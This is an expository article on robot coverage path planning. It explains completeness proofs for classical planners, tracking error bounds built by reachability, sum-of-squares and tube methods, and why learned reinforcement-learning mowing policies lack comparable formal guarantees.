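# Guarantees and learning in robot coverage planning: why formal error bounds are hard to obtain for learned policies

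## Coverage planning and the kinds of guarantee

Coverage path planning is the problem of finding a path along which a robot's tool or sensor passes over every reachable point of an area. An everyday example is a robotic lawn mower in a garden it has no map of, whose owner wants it to cut all the grass without hitting anything. *Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 works, lists applications including floor cleaning, spray painting, seabed mapping, oil-spill cleaning and mine clearance. A missed strip matters little on a lawn, but in a minefield it can kill someone, so a proof of full coverage is much more valuable there than good average performance.

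Coverage tasks differ in how close the robot must come to a point to cover it. *Learning Coverage Paths in Unknown Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg, 2023) calls this distance the coverage radius. The robot covers a point when its centre is within that radius of the point and the point is in its field of view. The paper calls the task lawn mowing when the coverage radius is no larger than the robot's own radius, and exploration when it is larger. Its simulated mower has a body radius and a coverage radius of 15 cm. One of its simulated explorers has a body radius of 8 cm and covers whatever its laser range-finder (lidar) can detect out to 7 m.

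This difference matters for safety. An explorer can cover much of a room from the doorway. A mower has to bring its body right up to every wall and flowerpot, because even when it touches a wall, the grass at the foot of that wall is a full robot radius from its centre. The owner's two wishes therefore conflict along every edge of the lawn. A round mower of that size also cannot get into a square corner, and leaves about 48 square centimetres uncut in each one, whatever path it takes. This is why the definition includes the word "reachable".

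With a map, a planner can work offline, before the robot moves. Finding the shortest covering path is still NP-hard, which means that no known method finds it quickly for every large area. Without a map, the robot has to plan online while it builds a map of obstacles from its sensor readings. No online method can find the shortest path in general, because the robot has to choose turns before it has the information that would show them to be wrong. The robot also keeps a coverage map, which records the points it has covered.

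### Two ways to drive the mower

The traditional design is a pipeline in which sensors and software first build a map. A model-based planner, which computes from an explicit model of the area and the robot, then turns the map into a path. A tracking controller turns the path into motor commands and steers the robot back whenever it drifts off the path.

The planner usually works with a much simplified model of the robot, because planning with the full physics is too slow to do in real time. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for bounding the gap between a simple model and a realistic one, with a car as the running example. The planner's car has a position, a heading and a constant speed, and can change its turn rate instantly. In the tracking controller's model, speed and turn rate build up gradually through acceleration, and disturbances push the car around.

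The alternative is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Jonnarth and colleagues use a neural network as the policy. Its inputs are maps centred on the robot and lidar distances, and its outputs are a forward speed and a turning speed. Such a policy is end-to-end because it outputs motor commands directly, with no planned path in between. Many learned coverage methods train only one component of a classical planner, such as the choice of the order in which the robot visits the parts of an area. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts the network so that its actions receive more of a numerical reward.

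The mathematical framework for this training is the partially observable Markov decision process. Time runs in steps, each half a second long for the simulated mower. At every step the world is in some state, which consists of the full shape of the garden, all its obstacles, the points already covered, and the robot's position and heading. The process is "partially observable" because the robot has only an observation, which contains the part of the garden it has mapped so far, its latest sensor readings, the coverage map, and its own position. The policy picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the present state and the action. The robot also receives a reward, which might include points for newly cut ground and a deduction for a collision.

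Training aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward r at step t adds γᵗ × r to the sum, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. Jonnarth and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At half a second per step, a reward 50 seconds away keeps 37% of its value, and one five minutes away keeps about a quarter of one per cent. Discounting keeps the sum finite however long the run lasts, and it favours policies that cover the area sooner.

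### Five guarantees

Words like "complete", "safe" and "reliable" can refer to quite different claims about a robot. A guarantee is a statement that someone can prove, and its meaning depends mostly on its quantifiers, which specify the areas and disturbances it applies to, how long it holds, and how often. Five such guarantees matter for coverage robots, and people often confuse them.

1. Completeness: for every area in a stated class, there is a finite time by which the robot has covered every reachable point.
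2. Tracking error bound: for every starting error in a stated set, every path the planner may produce and every disturbance in a stated set, the difference between where the robot is and where its path puts it stays within a stated bound at all times.
3. Collision avoidance: for every arrangement of obstacles in a stated class and every disturbance in a stated set, the robot never hits anything.
4. Path length ratio: for every area in a stated class, the robot's path is at most c times as long as the shortest path that covers the area.
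5. Failure probability: with probability at least 1 − δ over areas drawn from a stated distribution, the robot covers the area without a collision.

Completeness requires a planner to cover any given area in a finite time, but it sets no deadline. The time may depend on the area, and a planner that needed a month for an ordinary garden would still be complete. In *TRACE*, a planner for unknown areas, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) define coverage of a grid as complete if the robot has covered every free cell after some finite number of steps. In *C*, Shen, Wilson and Gupta (2025) define complete coverage for the points of a continuous area and a total time T.

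Completeness rules out a lot, even though it may look like a weak property. A mower that bounces off fences at random will probably cut nearly everything if it runs for long enough, but it is not guaranteed to finish within any finite time. Shen and colleagues use this difference to separate random methods from systematic ones. A short T99, the time a robot needs to cover 99% of an area, does not amount to completeness either, since the last 1% of a 500-square-metre lawn is 5 square metres of uncut grass.

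A tracking error bound covers the worst case at every moment. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of errors, since the error may include heading and speed as well as position. If the error starts in a given initial set, it must remain in the bounding set for all later time, whatever input the planner chooses and whatever disturbance occurs within the allowed range, such as a gust during the sharpest turn. An average error of two centimetres over a hundred test runs is useful to know, but it does not establish a limit on the worst case. The definition also requires a planned path, because tracking error is the deviation from that path.

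A bound on tracking error can often be turned into a guarantee against collisions. If the robot never strays more than 10 cm from its path, the planner can enlarge every obstacle by 10 cm, on top of the allowance for the robot's width. A path that clears the enlarged obstacles then keeps the robot clear of the real ones. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of adding a safety margin by rule of thumb. Such a margin may well help, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids collisions, because nobody has shown that the error stays within it.

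When other things can move, a mower cannot guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a child may run into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore separates several safety properties. Static safety means that the robot hits no stationary obstacle, and passive safety means that the robot is at a standstill if a collision occurs. The paper proves both, along with two further variants of passive safety, for models of ground robots with uncertain sensors and imperfect actuators. It also proves liveness properties, which show that the safety rules still let the robot reach its goal. These proofs are useful because a mower could satisfy collision avoidance by never leaving its charging station. Complete coverage does not imply safety either, since a mower can cover the whole lawn while hitting obstacles.

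A path length ratio compares the robot's path with the shortest possible one, which is a harsh comparison in an unknown garden because the shortest path is that of someone who had the map from the start. Published ratios can also be narrower than a general bound on path length. The *TRACE* planner divides the uncovered ground into regions and maintains a tour, an order for visiting them, which it patches whenever a region splits into several. Shen and colleagues prove that the patched tour is at most 1 + 2S/L times as long as the best tour, where L is the length of the best tour and S is a sum over all the splits so far. A split into J new regions adds (J + 1) × r to S, where r is the distance from the old region's centre to the farthest new one. The bound covers the travel between regions but not the mowing inside them, and it can't be calculated for a garden in advance because its value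 depends on how the run unfolds.

A bound on failure probability is the only one of the five guarantees that allows exceptions. With δ = 0.01, the mower may fail in about a hundred of ten thousand gardens drawn from the stated distribution. The probability is taken over gardens, so the mower may fail in the same awkward garden every week without violating the bound.

### Every guarantee rests on a model

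All five sentences depend on the word "stated". A proof concerns mathematical objects, such as a grid, an equation of motion, a set of disturbances or a probability distribution, and it applies to the garden only as far as the garden matches them. The completeness theorem for *TRACE* assumes static obstacles, a finite grid and free cells that all connect with one another. These assumptions are reasonable, but they can fail on an ordinary day if somebody leaves a bicycle on the lawn or shuts the gate between the front and the back. The robot's knowledge of its own position matters as much. If the wheels slip and the position estimate is off by the width of a blade, the coverage map records an uncut strip as cut, and the mower finishes its provably complete path with grass left over. The theorem remains true, but it applies only to a mower that knows where it is.

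The decisive assumption in a tracking error bound is the disturbance set. In their car example, Chen and colleagues allow disturbances of up to 0.02 in each direction of travel, against a planned speed of 0.1. The proof therefore covers a sideways slip at a fifth of the planned speed. If the car slips at a third of that speed, the error is no longer guaranteed to stay within the bound.

Learned policies face the same gap between model and world. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning*, Jonnarth, Johansson and Felsberg (2024) moved coverage policies from simulation to a real robot and described how the robot departs from the simulated decision process. Wheels slip and position readings are noisy. Inertia and delays make the next state depend on more than the present state and action, which breaks the Markov assumption. The robot also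 keeps moving while its computer works, so each action responds to a slightly old observation. The delay on their robot was 50 milliseconds. At 0.26 metres per second, the top speed of the simulated mower, a robot would travel 1.3 cm in that time, which is negligible on an open lawn but significant beside a flowerpot with no clearance.

Effects like wheel slip are hard to model, and in the earlier simulation work Jonnarth and colleagues give this as a reason for using reinforcement learning: the robot can adapt to its conditions without an explicit model of them. This helps the robot act, but anyone who wants to prove something about the policy must still specify the gardens, robot and disturbances that the proof is to cover, then reason about how a network of some 800,000 parameters behaves under all those conditions.

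So far, learned coverage methods have mostly come with measurements rather than guarantees. The survey by Shen and colleagues concludes that these methods still lack guarantees on completeness, safety, generalisation and robustness. The simulated mower of Jonnarth and colleagues touched an obstacle once every 150 to 250 seconds, or roughly every 30 to 50 metres. The vast majority of these contacts were glancing, and none was head-on. These figures are informative, but none of the five sentences follows from them. Which of the five can anyone prove of a learned policy, and what does the proof require in reduced speed, uncut grass or extra assumptions?

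## How classical planners prove complete coverage

Classical planners have had completeness proofs for decades. The proofs are short, and they show what one would have to prove about a learned policy to get the same result.

### Sweeping a line across the lawn

*Coverage Path Planning: The Boustrophedon Cellular Decomposition* (Choset and Pignon, 1997) presents one of the best-known constructions. "Boustrophedon" means "the way of the ox", after the way an ox ploughs a field in parallel furrows, turning at each end. A robot can easily cover an open rectangle like this. Obstacles make it harder, so the method divides the area into obstacle-free cells, which requires a map.

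The planner first enlarges every obstacle by the robot's radius so it can treat the robot as a point. It then sweeps a vertical line across the map from left to right and tracks how many pieces the obstacles cut the line into. On a rectangular lawn with a pond in the middle, the sweep goes as follows.

1. At the left edge of the lawn the line is in one piece, and the planner opens one cell.
2. At the pond's leftmost point the line splits in two. The planner closes the current cell and opens two new ones, above and below the pond.
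3. As the line crosses the pond, each corner of the bank changes the outline of an open cell. The planner records the new edge and opens nothing.
4. At the pond's rightmost point the two pieces of the line join up again. The planner closes both cells and opens a single new one, which runs to the right edge.

This gives four cells. A vertical line through any cell crosses it in one unbroken segment, so the robot can drive along that segment, move sideways by about its own width, and drive back along the next one. The same idea works for curved obstacles, because cells need to begin and end only at critical points, where the number of unbroken segments changes. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Coverage Path Planning in the Plane* defines these points with Morse theory, a branch of mathematics that relates the shape of a space to the critical points of functions on it.

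An older method, the trapezoidal decomposition, also starts a new cell at every corner of an obstacle, which wastes passes. Choset and Pignon give the example of two neighbouring cells, each two and a half robot widths across. Each cell needs three passes, six in total, but a single merged cell five widths across would need only five.

The planner then builds a graph with a node for each cell and a link between cells that touch. It walks through this graph depth-first, moving to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise backtracking until it reaches a cell that has one. On the pond lawn, it visits the left cell, the cell below the pond, the right cell and the cell above the pond, without backtracking.

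The completeness proof is short. Polygons have finitely many corners, so the sweep creates finitely many cells, and every free point lies in one of them. If the free area is connected, the graph of adjacent cells is too, so a depth-first walk reaches every cell. The robot covers each cell in finitely many passes, so it covers the whole free area in finite time.

The weak step in the proof is the claim that parallel passes cover a cell. Where an obstacle's edge runs at a sharp angle to the passes, the robot misses slivers of ground along the edge because it moves sideways by a whole width between passes. Choset and Pignon saw this in their simulation and gave two remedies. The robot can take shorter side steps, which shrink the slivers but take longer, or it can make a final lap around every obstacle. A proof of complete coverage needs something like that final lap.

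### Driving around a tree

*Spanning-tree based coverage of continuous areas by a mobile robot* (Gabriely and Rimon, 2001) replaces the area with a grid to remove slanted edges. Its method, spanning-tree covering, assumes a square tool and has four steps.

1. Divide the area into square cells the size of the tool, and group these into blocks of two by two. Discard every block that an obstacle touches.
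2. Link each remaining block to the blocks that share a side with it.
3. Choose a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the blocks without forming a ring.
4. Drive around the tree through the small cells, keeping it always on the same side, until the robot is back where it started.

Suppose the cutter is 30 cm square and the lawn is 1.8 m square, with a 60 cm flowerbed in the middle. The lawn has 36 cells, of which the flowerbed takes up four. The other 32 form eight blocks in a ring around it. Dropping any one of the ring's eight links leaves a spanning tree. If the planner drops the link between the top-left and top-middle blocks, the mower visits the cells in this order:

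```
19  20   1   2   3   4
18  21  32  31  30   5
17  22  ##  ##  29   6
16  23  ##  ##  28   7
15  24  25  26  27   8
14  13  12  11  10   9
```

The mower runs clockwise around the outside for 20 cells, turns inwards at the missing link, and comes back anticlockwise beside the flowerbed for the other 12. After 32 moves, or 9.6 metres, it is back at its starting cell and has mown every free cell once. No closed route that covers all 32 cells can be shorter, because each move enters only one cell.

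The proof that this always works builds the loop one block at a time. A single block gives a loop of four cells. When the next link in the tree leads to a new block, the existing loop has a step that runs alongside the shared edge, and so does the small loop inside the new block. Replacing those two steps with two that cross the edge joins the loops into one, which passes through all the old cells and the four new ones. Once every block is in, a single loop, called a Hamiltonian cycle, visits every cell exactly once. An arbitrary grid may not have such a cycle, and finding one can be very hard. Yehoshua, Agmon and Kaminka, who extend the method, describe its key idea as approximating the area by a grid that is certain to have one.

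A mower without a map can build the tree as it drives by checking which neighbouring blocks are free each time it enters a new one. Gabriely and Rimon's online version still covers each cell once, in time proportional to the number of cells. They also give an "ant-like" version in which the robot leaves markers on the ground. These markers record where the robot has been, so it needs only a fixed amount of memory however large the area is.

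All of this holds for the grid, which only approximates the lawn. If a flowerpot stands in one cell of a corner block, the method discards the whole block, and the three free cells, about a quarter of a square metre, stay uncut. LaValle's textbook therefore presents the method as approximate in *Spanning tree covering*.

### A count that has to fall

Both proofs rest on the same argument. Let U be the number of reachable cells that the robot has not yet covered, and call a stretch of its path a leg. Complete coverage follows from three conditions:

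1. U is finite at the start.
2. As long as U is above zero, the planner produces a leg that takes a finite time and covers at least one new cell.
3. Covered cells stay covered.

U is a whole number that drops by at least one with every leg, so it reaches zero after finitely many legs.

Without a map, the robot also has to find the next uncovered cell and know when none are left. For both, it only needs to keep a list of the uncovered cells that border the area it has covered. Because the reachable cells are connected, any route from the covered area to an uncovered cell includes a covered cell next to an uncovered one. An empty list therefore means that the robot has covered every reachable cell.

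The argument assumes very little about the planner, so its bound is loose. The robot never needs to enter the same cell twice in one leg, so on a grid of N cells each leg has at most N moves. With at most N legs, the whole run has at most N² moves. A 500-square-metre lawn has about 5,600 cells 30 cm wide, so the bound is about 31 million moves, or 9,400 km. A mower moving at 0.26 metres per second would need more than a year to travel that far.

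The argument does need a rule that forces U to decrease. A mower that bounces around at random has no such rule. A learned policy may lower U quickly in every test, but proving complete coverage requires showing that its network always picks a leg that satisfies condition 2.

### C*: complete coverage without a map

C*, the 2025 planner by Shen and colleagues, applies this reasoning to unknown areas without maintaining a fine grid. It draws parallel lines, called laps, spaced w apart across the free ground the robot has seen so far. It places nodes on the laps only beside obstacles or unseen ground, links them to their neighbours on the same lap and on adjacent laps, and prunes unnecessary nodes. The resulting graph, called the rapidly covering graph, stays small because a lap across open ground needs little more than a node at each end.

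Each node starts open, and the planner closes it once the robot has visited it. From its current node, the robot moves to an open neighbour, checking the lap to the left first, then up the current lap, then down it, then the lap to the right. This fixed order alone makes the robot work across the area from left to right in back-and-forth passes.

The robot eventually reaches a dead end, where every neighbouring node is closed. To get out, C* keeps a list of retreat nodes, which are open nodes within √2 × w of the robot's path. These correspond to the border cells in the general argument. The robot takes the shortest route to the nearest retreat node and resumes its passes there. If the list is empty, coverage is complete.

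C* also detects coverage holes, such as a pocket of long grass between a shed and a strip the robot has just mown. When the robot is about to leave a hole behind, the planner plots a short tour of it and sends the robot through at once. This saves a return trip, but completeness doesn't depend on it, because a retreat node would eventually bring the robot back.

The proof that C* completely covers the obstacle-free space has four steps. First, the graph spreads through all of the free space, because that space is connected and the planner keeps adding nodes at the edge of the unseen area. Second, the finished graph has nodes close to every boundary. Third, the order in which the planner chooses nodes sends the robot along every lap, and laps that are close enough together leave no gaps. Fourth, retreat nodes let the robot leave every dead end.

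The proof does not specify a decreasing count. Such a count has to include every position where a node could ever be placed. A bounded area has finitely many of these positions, because neighbouring samples on a lap are at least w apart, and so are neighbouring laps. Counting only the open nodes would not work, because their number rises whenever the robot looks around a corner. A node that the robot reaches halfway along an uncovered lap also stays open until a second visit.

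The theorem depends on several assumptions, some of which the paper states and some of which are implicit in the construction:

- The area is bounded, and its free space is connected.
- The laps are at most two coverage radii apart (w ≤ 2r, where r is the coverage radius).
- The robot knows its position, and its range-finder puts obstacles in the right place on the map.
- The robot can drive every link in the graph as drawn.
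- Obstacles stay where they are. Shen and colleagues leave moving ones to future work.

The condition on w closes the gaps between laps, but it doesn't guarantee full coverage at the edges. In the proof, the outermost nodes lie within w of a boundary. If the coverage radius is 15 cm and the laps are 30 cm apart, a node 30 cm from a wall leaves a 15 cm strip that the tool can't reach from there. The guarantee therefore holds at obstacle edges only up to the sampling resolution, much as in Choset and Pignon's method.

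Shen and colleagues, who designed C*, compared it with seven earlier planners in simulated areas of 50 by 50 metres: an island, an indoor floor plan and twenty randomly generated layouts. The robot had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a laser range of 15 metres, and all eight planners worked at a resolution of one metre. C* covered the areas faster than the others, with fewer turns, shorter paths and less overlap. Each planning step took about a hundredth of a second.

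C* goes to the nearest retreat node, whereas *TRACE* plans a tour of all the uncovered regions. Shen and colleagues report that TRACE outperforms six other planners on the same four measures.

### Short paths are much harder to guarantee

Arkin, Fekete and Mitchell showed in *Approximation algorithms for lawn mowing and milling* (2000) that finding the shortest covering path is NP-hard even with a perfect map. This holds both for lawn mowing, where the cutter may leave the region it has to cover, and for milling, where it must stay inside. For milling, they also gave fast approximation algorithms with paths proven to be at most 2.5 times as long as the shortest possible, or 2.2 times when the region has only right-angled corners and no holes.

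For lawn mowing with a round cutter, the algorithm with the best known approximation ratio covers the lawn with hexagons that each fit under the cutter, then computes a tour through their centres. Finding the shortest such tour is a travelling-salesman problem, and if the method used to solve it has ratio α, the ratio for lawn mowing is 2√3 × α. Since α can be arbitrarily close to 1, this comes to just under 3.5.

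Real gardens also contain obstacles. *Approximation Algorithms for Lawn Mowing with Obstacles* (Fekete, Kleist and colleagues, 2025) covers convex obstacles with room for the mower to pass between them. Its general approximation ratio is 21.5. The ratio falls to about 6.5 when the obstacles are large compared with the cutter, and to 4.96 when they are at least 2 + π cutter radii apart, which is 77 cm for a 15 cm radius. A proof that a lawn with a shortest possible tour of 1 km will take no more than 21.5 km is of little use to someone buying a mower, although typical tours may be far shorter than these worst-case limits.

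One step in their proof shows that the cutter can reach a given point on an obstacle's straight edge, without overlapping the obstacle, only when its centre is in one exact position. Every complete tour must therefore follow every straight edge with the cutter's centre exactly one radius away, which leaves no clearance. A real mower can't hold a line that precisely, so it has to leave some of the grass along the edge uncut for safety.

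For planners without a map, called online planners, researchers call the path length ratio the competitive ratio. In *Competitive on-line coverage of grid environments by a mobile robot* (2003), Gabriely and Rimon report that no online planner can guarantee a ratio below 2 on general grids. Someone who knows the rule a planner follows can always design an area where the robot travels almost twice as far as it would with a map.

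This is consistent with their 2001 result, in which an online robot covers each cell exactly once, because the earlier method discards any block that an obstacle touches. The remaining cells always have a Hamiltonian cycle. The 2003 version also covers the free cells in the discarded blocks, so it has to retrace some ground. Its path is at most (n + m) × D long, where D is the tool size, n is the number of cells and m is the number of cells that touch a boundary. Since m is never more than n, and even the best path has to visit all n cells, the path is never more than twice the optimal length. This matches the lower bound, so no online planner has a better worst-case ratio.

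On ordinary lawns, the ratio of path length to the minimum is well below 2. An open square of 75 by 75 cells has 5,625 cells, of which 296 touch the boundary, so the path is at most about 5% longer than the minimum. The ratio approaches 2 only in places like mazes of one-cell-wide corridors, where every cell touches a wall.

*Optimality and Competitiveness of Exploring Polygons by Mobile Robots* recounts a proof that exploration, by contrast, has no constant limit on its competitive ratio, because with k obstacles the ratio grows at least in proportion to √k, even if all the obstacles are rectangles. A mower has to visit every cell even when it has the map, which sets a minimum length for the best path. An explorer with the map may be able to see everything from a few well-chosen spots, but without the map it has to search for them.

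A limited battery also makes the mower's problem harder. Sharma, Dutta and Kim (2019), in *Optimal Online Coverage Path Planning with Energy Constraints*, consider a robot of width L that can travel a distance B per charge and has one charging station. Earlier work had proved that the competitive ratio must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of B/L. Their algorithm achieves that rate for both total distance and number of trips by exploring the area in bands of increasing distance from the station. The best earlier online method had a ratio that grew in proportion to B/L.

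### What the proofs assume, and what the patterns cost

The count U that the planner drives to zero is stored in the robot's memory, and it matches the number of uncut cells on the lawn only if the robot's position estimate and map are correct. If the range-finder registers a wall where there is only a shadow, the planner removes the cells behind it from the reachable set, and the robot finishes without cutting them. The proofs also assume that the robot follows its path exactly, which no robot does, and that obstacles don't move.

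These problems appeared as soon as Choset and Pignon tested their planner on a real robot, on a carpet with cardboard obstacles. The planner worked in small areas, but in larger ones the robot's dead reckoning (its running estimate of position from its own movements) drifted enough that the passes were no longer parallel. They also found the approach extremely sensitive to initial conditions.

Shen and colleagues tested C* in simulation with noise in the laser, compass and position estimate. The position errors had a standard deviation of 2 to 12 cm, and 12 cm is 40% of the cutting width of a 30 cm mower. But they measured coverage on a one-metre grid, which is too coarse to detect a missed strip 10 cm wide. They also ran C* on a real robot in a 7 by 7 metre laboratory, with buffer zones around the obstacles to allow for inertia and position error. The robot covered all the ground outside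 those zones.

Fixed patterns involve extra turns and overlap even when every assumption holds. The number of turns depends largely on the direction of the passes. On a lawn of 20 by 5 metres, a 30 cm mower needs 17 passes lengthwise and 67 crosswise, so mowing crosswise adds 50 turns. The type of pattern matters too. On one map in LINKS Lab's *ε⋆* (2019), the back-and-forth planner ε* made 291 turns, spanning-tree coverage made 348, and a spiral method made 407. Every retreat from a dead end adds overlap, since the robot drives over ground it has already covered.

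Turns slow a robot down, and Ramesh (2025) notes in *Planning and Replanning Near-optimal Robot Coverage Paths in Partially Unknown Environments* that cameras and cleaning tools also tend to work badly during turns. Ramesh's planner covers a known area with the fewest possible horizontal and vertical lines. The lines must still be joined into a path, and minimising turns is a hard problem of its own. Fekete and Krupke (2019) proved that even finding a set of separate loops that covers a grid with the fewest turns is NP-hard, resolving a question that had been on a public list of open problems for 15 years.

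Good plans of this kind are also slow to revise. When the robot meets an unmapped obstacle, it may have to stand still while the planner computes a new path. Ramesh limits the computation to the time left before the robot reaches the obstacle and accepts the best path found by then. An end-to-end policy has no path to recompute, which is part of its appeal in an unmapped garden.

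## How a tracking error bound is built and what it costs in coverage

The completeness proofs assume that the robot follows its path exactly. A tracking error bound replaces this with the assumption that the robot stays within a set distance of the path, which a real robot can do. Planning with this bound requires extra passes in open areas, and the robot may still leave ground uncut along every wall.

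### A quantity that cannot rise past a limit

Let x be the tracking error. Subtracting the plan's equations of motion from the robot's gives an equation for how x changes over time. Once the designer has chosen a tracking controller, this rate of change must depend only on x, the planner's input v (such as the planned speed and turn rate) and the disturbance d. It must not depend on the robot's position on the lawn, so that a single bound can apply to every path on every lawn. Common wheeled robots meet this condition if the error is measured in a frame that turns with the vehicle.

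The proof, which Li and colleagues give in general form, needs a storage function V that assigns a number to every possible error. V is zero when the error is zero, positive otherwise, and grows without limit as the error grows. The proof also needs a level γ with the following property:

whenever V(x) ≥ γ, dV/dt < 0 for every allowed v and every d in the disturbance set.

If the error starts in the region where V is at most γ, it stays there, so that region is the tracking error bound. Because V changes continuously, it could rise above γ only by crossing it, and at that moment it could not be falling. But the condition requires V to be falling whenever it equals γ, whatever the planner and the disturbance do.

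For this argument, V only needs to decrease at the level γ. Li and colleagues also require it to decrease everywhere outside the region, so the robot can recover from a large error. If a dog pushes the mower off its path, the error shrinks towards the region, but the bound does not hold until the error is back inside.

A robot that moves along a straight line shows the whole construction. Its planned position moves at speed v. Its motor sets a speed u, and wheel slip adds an unknown d of at most D in either direction. The tracking controller commands the planned speed plus a correction proportional to the error, u = v − kx. The error then obeys

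dx/dt = (v − kx + d) − v = −kx + d.

With V = x², the chain rule gives

dV/dt = 2x(−kx + d) ≤ −2|x| × (k|x| − D).

This is negative whenever |x| is greater than D/k, so the region where |x| is at most D/k is a tracking error bound. With slip of up to 3 cm per second and k = 1 per second, the robot stays within 3 cm of its plan.

The planned speed cancels out of the equation only if the motor can deliver whatever speed the controller commands. A robot that is 3 cm behind has to drive 3 cm per second faster than planned, so if its top speed is 0.26 metres per second, the planned speed can be at most 0.23. If the plan used the full top speed, the robot would have no spare speed to catch up, and a steady backward slip would make the tracking error grow without bound.

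If the robot's position reading can be wrong by up to M, the same calculation gives a bound of M + D/k. A more forceful controller, with a larger k, shrinks only the D/k term. For a mower that locates itself to within 2 cm, this method therefore cannot give a tracking error bound below 2 cm.

### A game between planner and tracker

In one dimension x² works as a storage function, but a robot with momentum needs a less obvious one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the best possible function numerically by treating tracking as a game. FaSTrack (Chen and colleagues) makes the realistic model of the robot the pursuer and the planner's simple model the evader, and the disturbance is assumed to help the evader.

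The value of the game at a given starting error is the largest distance the two models will reach from each other if both sides play optimally. This value cannot rise during the game, because the remaining errors are a subset of those over which the original maximum was taken. It therefore works as a storage function, and its lowest level gives the smallest error region that the tracker can guarantee.

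The computation assumes that the planner always moves in whatever way most increases the tracking error. Real planners don't do this deliberately, but the assumption makes the bound hold for every path the planner could produce, so the designer can compute the bound once, before the robot has sensed the garden. The computation also yields the best tracking controller, stored as a lookup table. The robot needs this controller only at the edge of the region and can use any other controller inside it. If the planning model is too agile for the robot to keep up with, the value may keep growing with time. The method then gives a bound that widens by a known amount the longer the robot drives.

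The computer solves the game on a grid covering the space of possible errors. For a car with five state variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate), Chen and colleagues used a grid of about 55 million points. The computation took 23 hours and gave a bound of 0.065 for a planned speed of 0.1. In simulation with random disturbances, the error stayed below 0.05 whenever the optimal controller was active, because both the planner's motion and the disturbances were less adverse than the game's worst case.

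The paper describes five variables as the limit of what is tractable. A sixth variable with 31 grid points would multiply the work by 31, turning 23 hours of computation into about a month. A quadrotor with ten variables was tractable only because its equations split into separate groups of four, four and two variables. That computation took 12 hours and gave an error bound of about 0.9 metres.

Hardware has since made small problems much faster to solve. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a related three-variable game in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a robot could recompute its safe region while driving, for instance when rain makes the grass slippery. But the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and their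 solver handles at most four.

Neural networks can replace the grid, and *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies them to systems with 13 and 40 variables. They are faster, but an approximation error can cause them to label an unsafe state safe, so the result no longer proves safety. Simulating many sample trajectories also becomes less effective as the number of variables grows. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) tested robot arms with four, six and eight variables and found that extra samples improved the estimate more slowly for arms with more variables, even when the sampling concentrated on the worst cases.

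### Polynomials, funnels and tubes

Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid by restricting V to polynomials. The designer must show that a certain polynomial, built from V and the equations of motion, is never negative. This is NP-hard in general, but manageable if the polynomial is a sum of squares. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². A computer can search for such a decomposition efficiently by convex optimisation, in which every local optimum is also global.

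The equations of motion must be polynomials too. A car's equations contain sines and cosines, so *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced these with polynomial approximations, valid for heading errors of up to 30 degrees. On a five-variable car, the sums-of-squares method took 5 minutes, compared with 25 hours for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Its bound was looser, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and because a polynomial controller can only approximate the best one. On a simpler car with four variables, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gave a bound of 0.1 metres in about 5 minutes, and sums of squares gave 0.3 metres in about 2 minutes.

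The advantage of sums of squares appears on larger systems. Singh and colleagues took under two hours to obtain a bound for an aeroplane model with eight closely coupled variables. At 6.5 metres per second, the bound on the error was 5.6 metres along the direction of flight and 3.8 metres to the side.

A bound can be tighter if it has to hold for only one manoeuvre. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016) computes a "funnel" around each of a set of prepared manoeuvres. If the robot starts inside the funnel's inlet, it stays inside the funnel until the manoeuvre ends. The planner can chain two manoeuvres when the outlet of the first funnel fits inside the inlet of the second. Computing each funnel took 20 to 25 minutes for a quadrotor and about an hour for a small aeroplane, both modelled with 12 variables. A mower needs few manoeuvres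 beyond straight passes and turns, so its library of funnels could be small.

Majumdar and Tedrake also flew the aeroplane through one manoeuvre 30 times, and it stayed inside the funnel every time. They had computed that funnel without allowing for disturbances, so the flights show that their model was accurate, not that the aeroplane would stay inside the funnel in gusts. They then set up 15 obstacle courses, which the planner received only after launch. The aeroplane got through 14 and clipped a pole in the other. On that flight, the planner had chosen an aggressive manoeuvre that drove the controls to their limits, which Majumdar and Tedrake had assumed would not happen when they computed the funnel.

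Tube model predictive control builds the margin into the planner. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In the tube version, the planner ignores disturbances but keeps further away from obstacles, and a second controller holds the robot in a tube around the plan. For linear systems, the size of the tube follows from adding up the disturbances. Suppose slip adds at most 1.5 cm of error in each half-second step, and the controller removes half of the existing error. The error can then never exceed 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 cm. The main restriction is linearity rather than the number of variables, and Majumdar and Tedrake describe these methods as generally limited to linear systems. A mower is nonlinear because its direction of motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading.

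Contraction metrics extend tubes to nonlinear systems. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which any two neighbouring trajectories of the controlled robot converge at some rate λ. A disturbance of at most D then keeps the robot in a tube whose radius is proportional to D/λ, much like D/k in the one-dimensional example. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) describes how to compute the controller and the tube in advance by convex optimisation. The contraction condition has to hold at every state, and checking it gets harder as variables are added, although there is no sharp limit on their number. The planner must also produce paths that the full model of the robot could follow exactly, so planning loses the convenience of a simple model.

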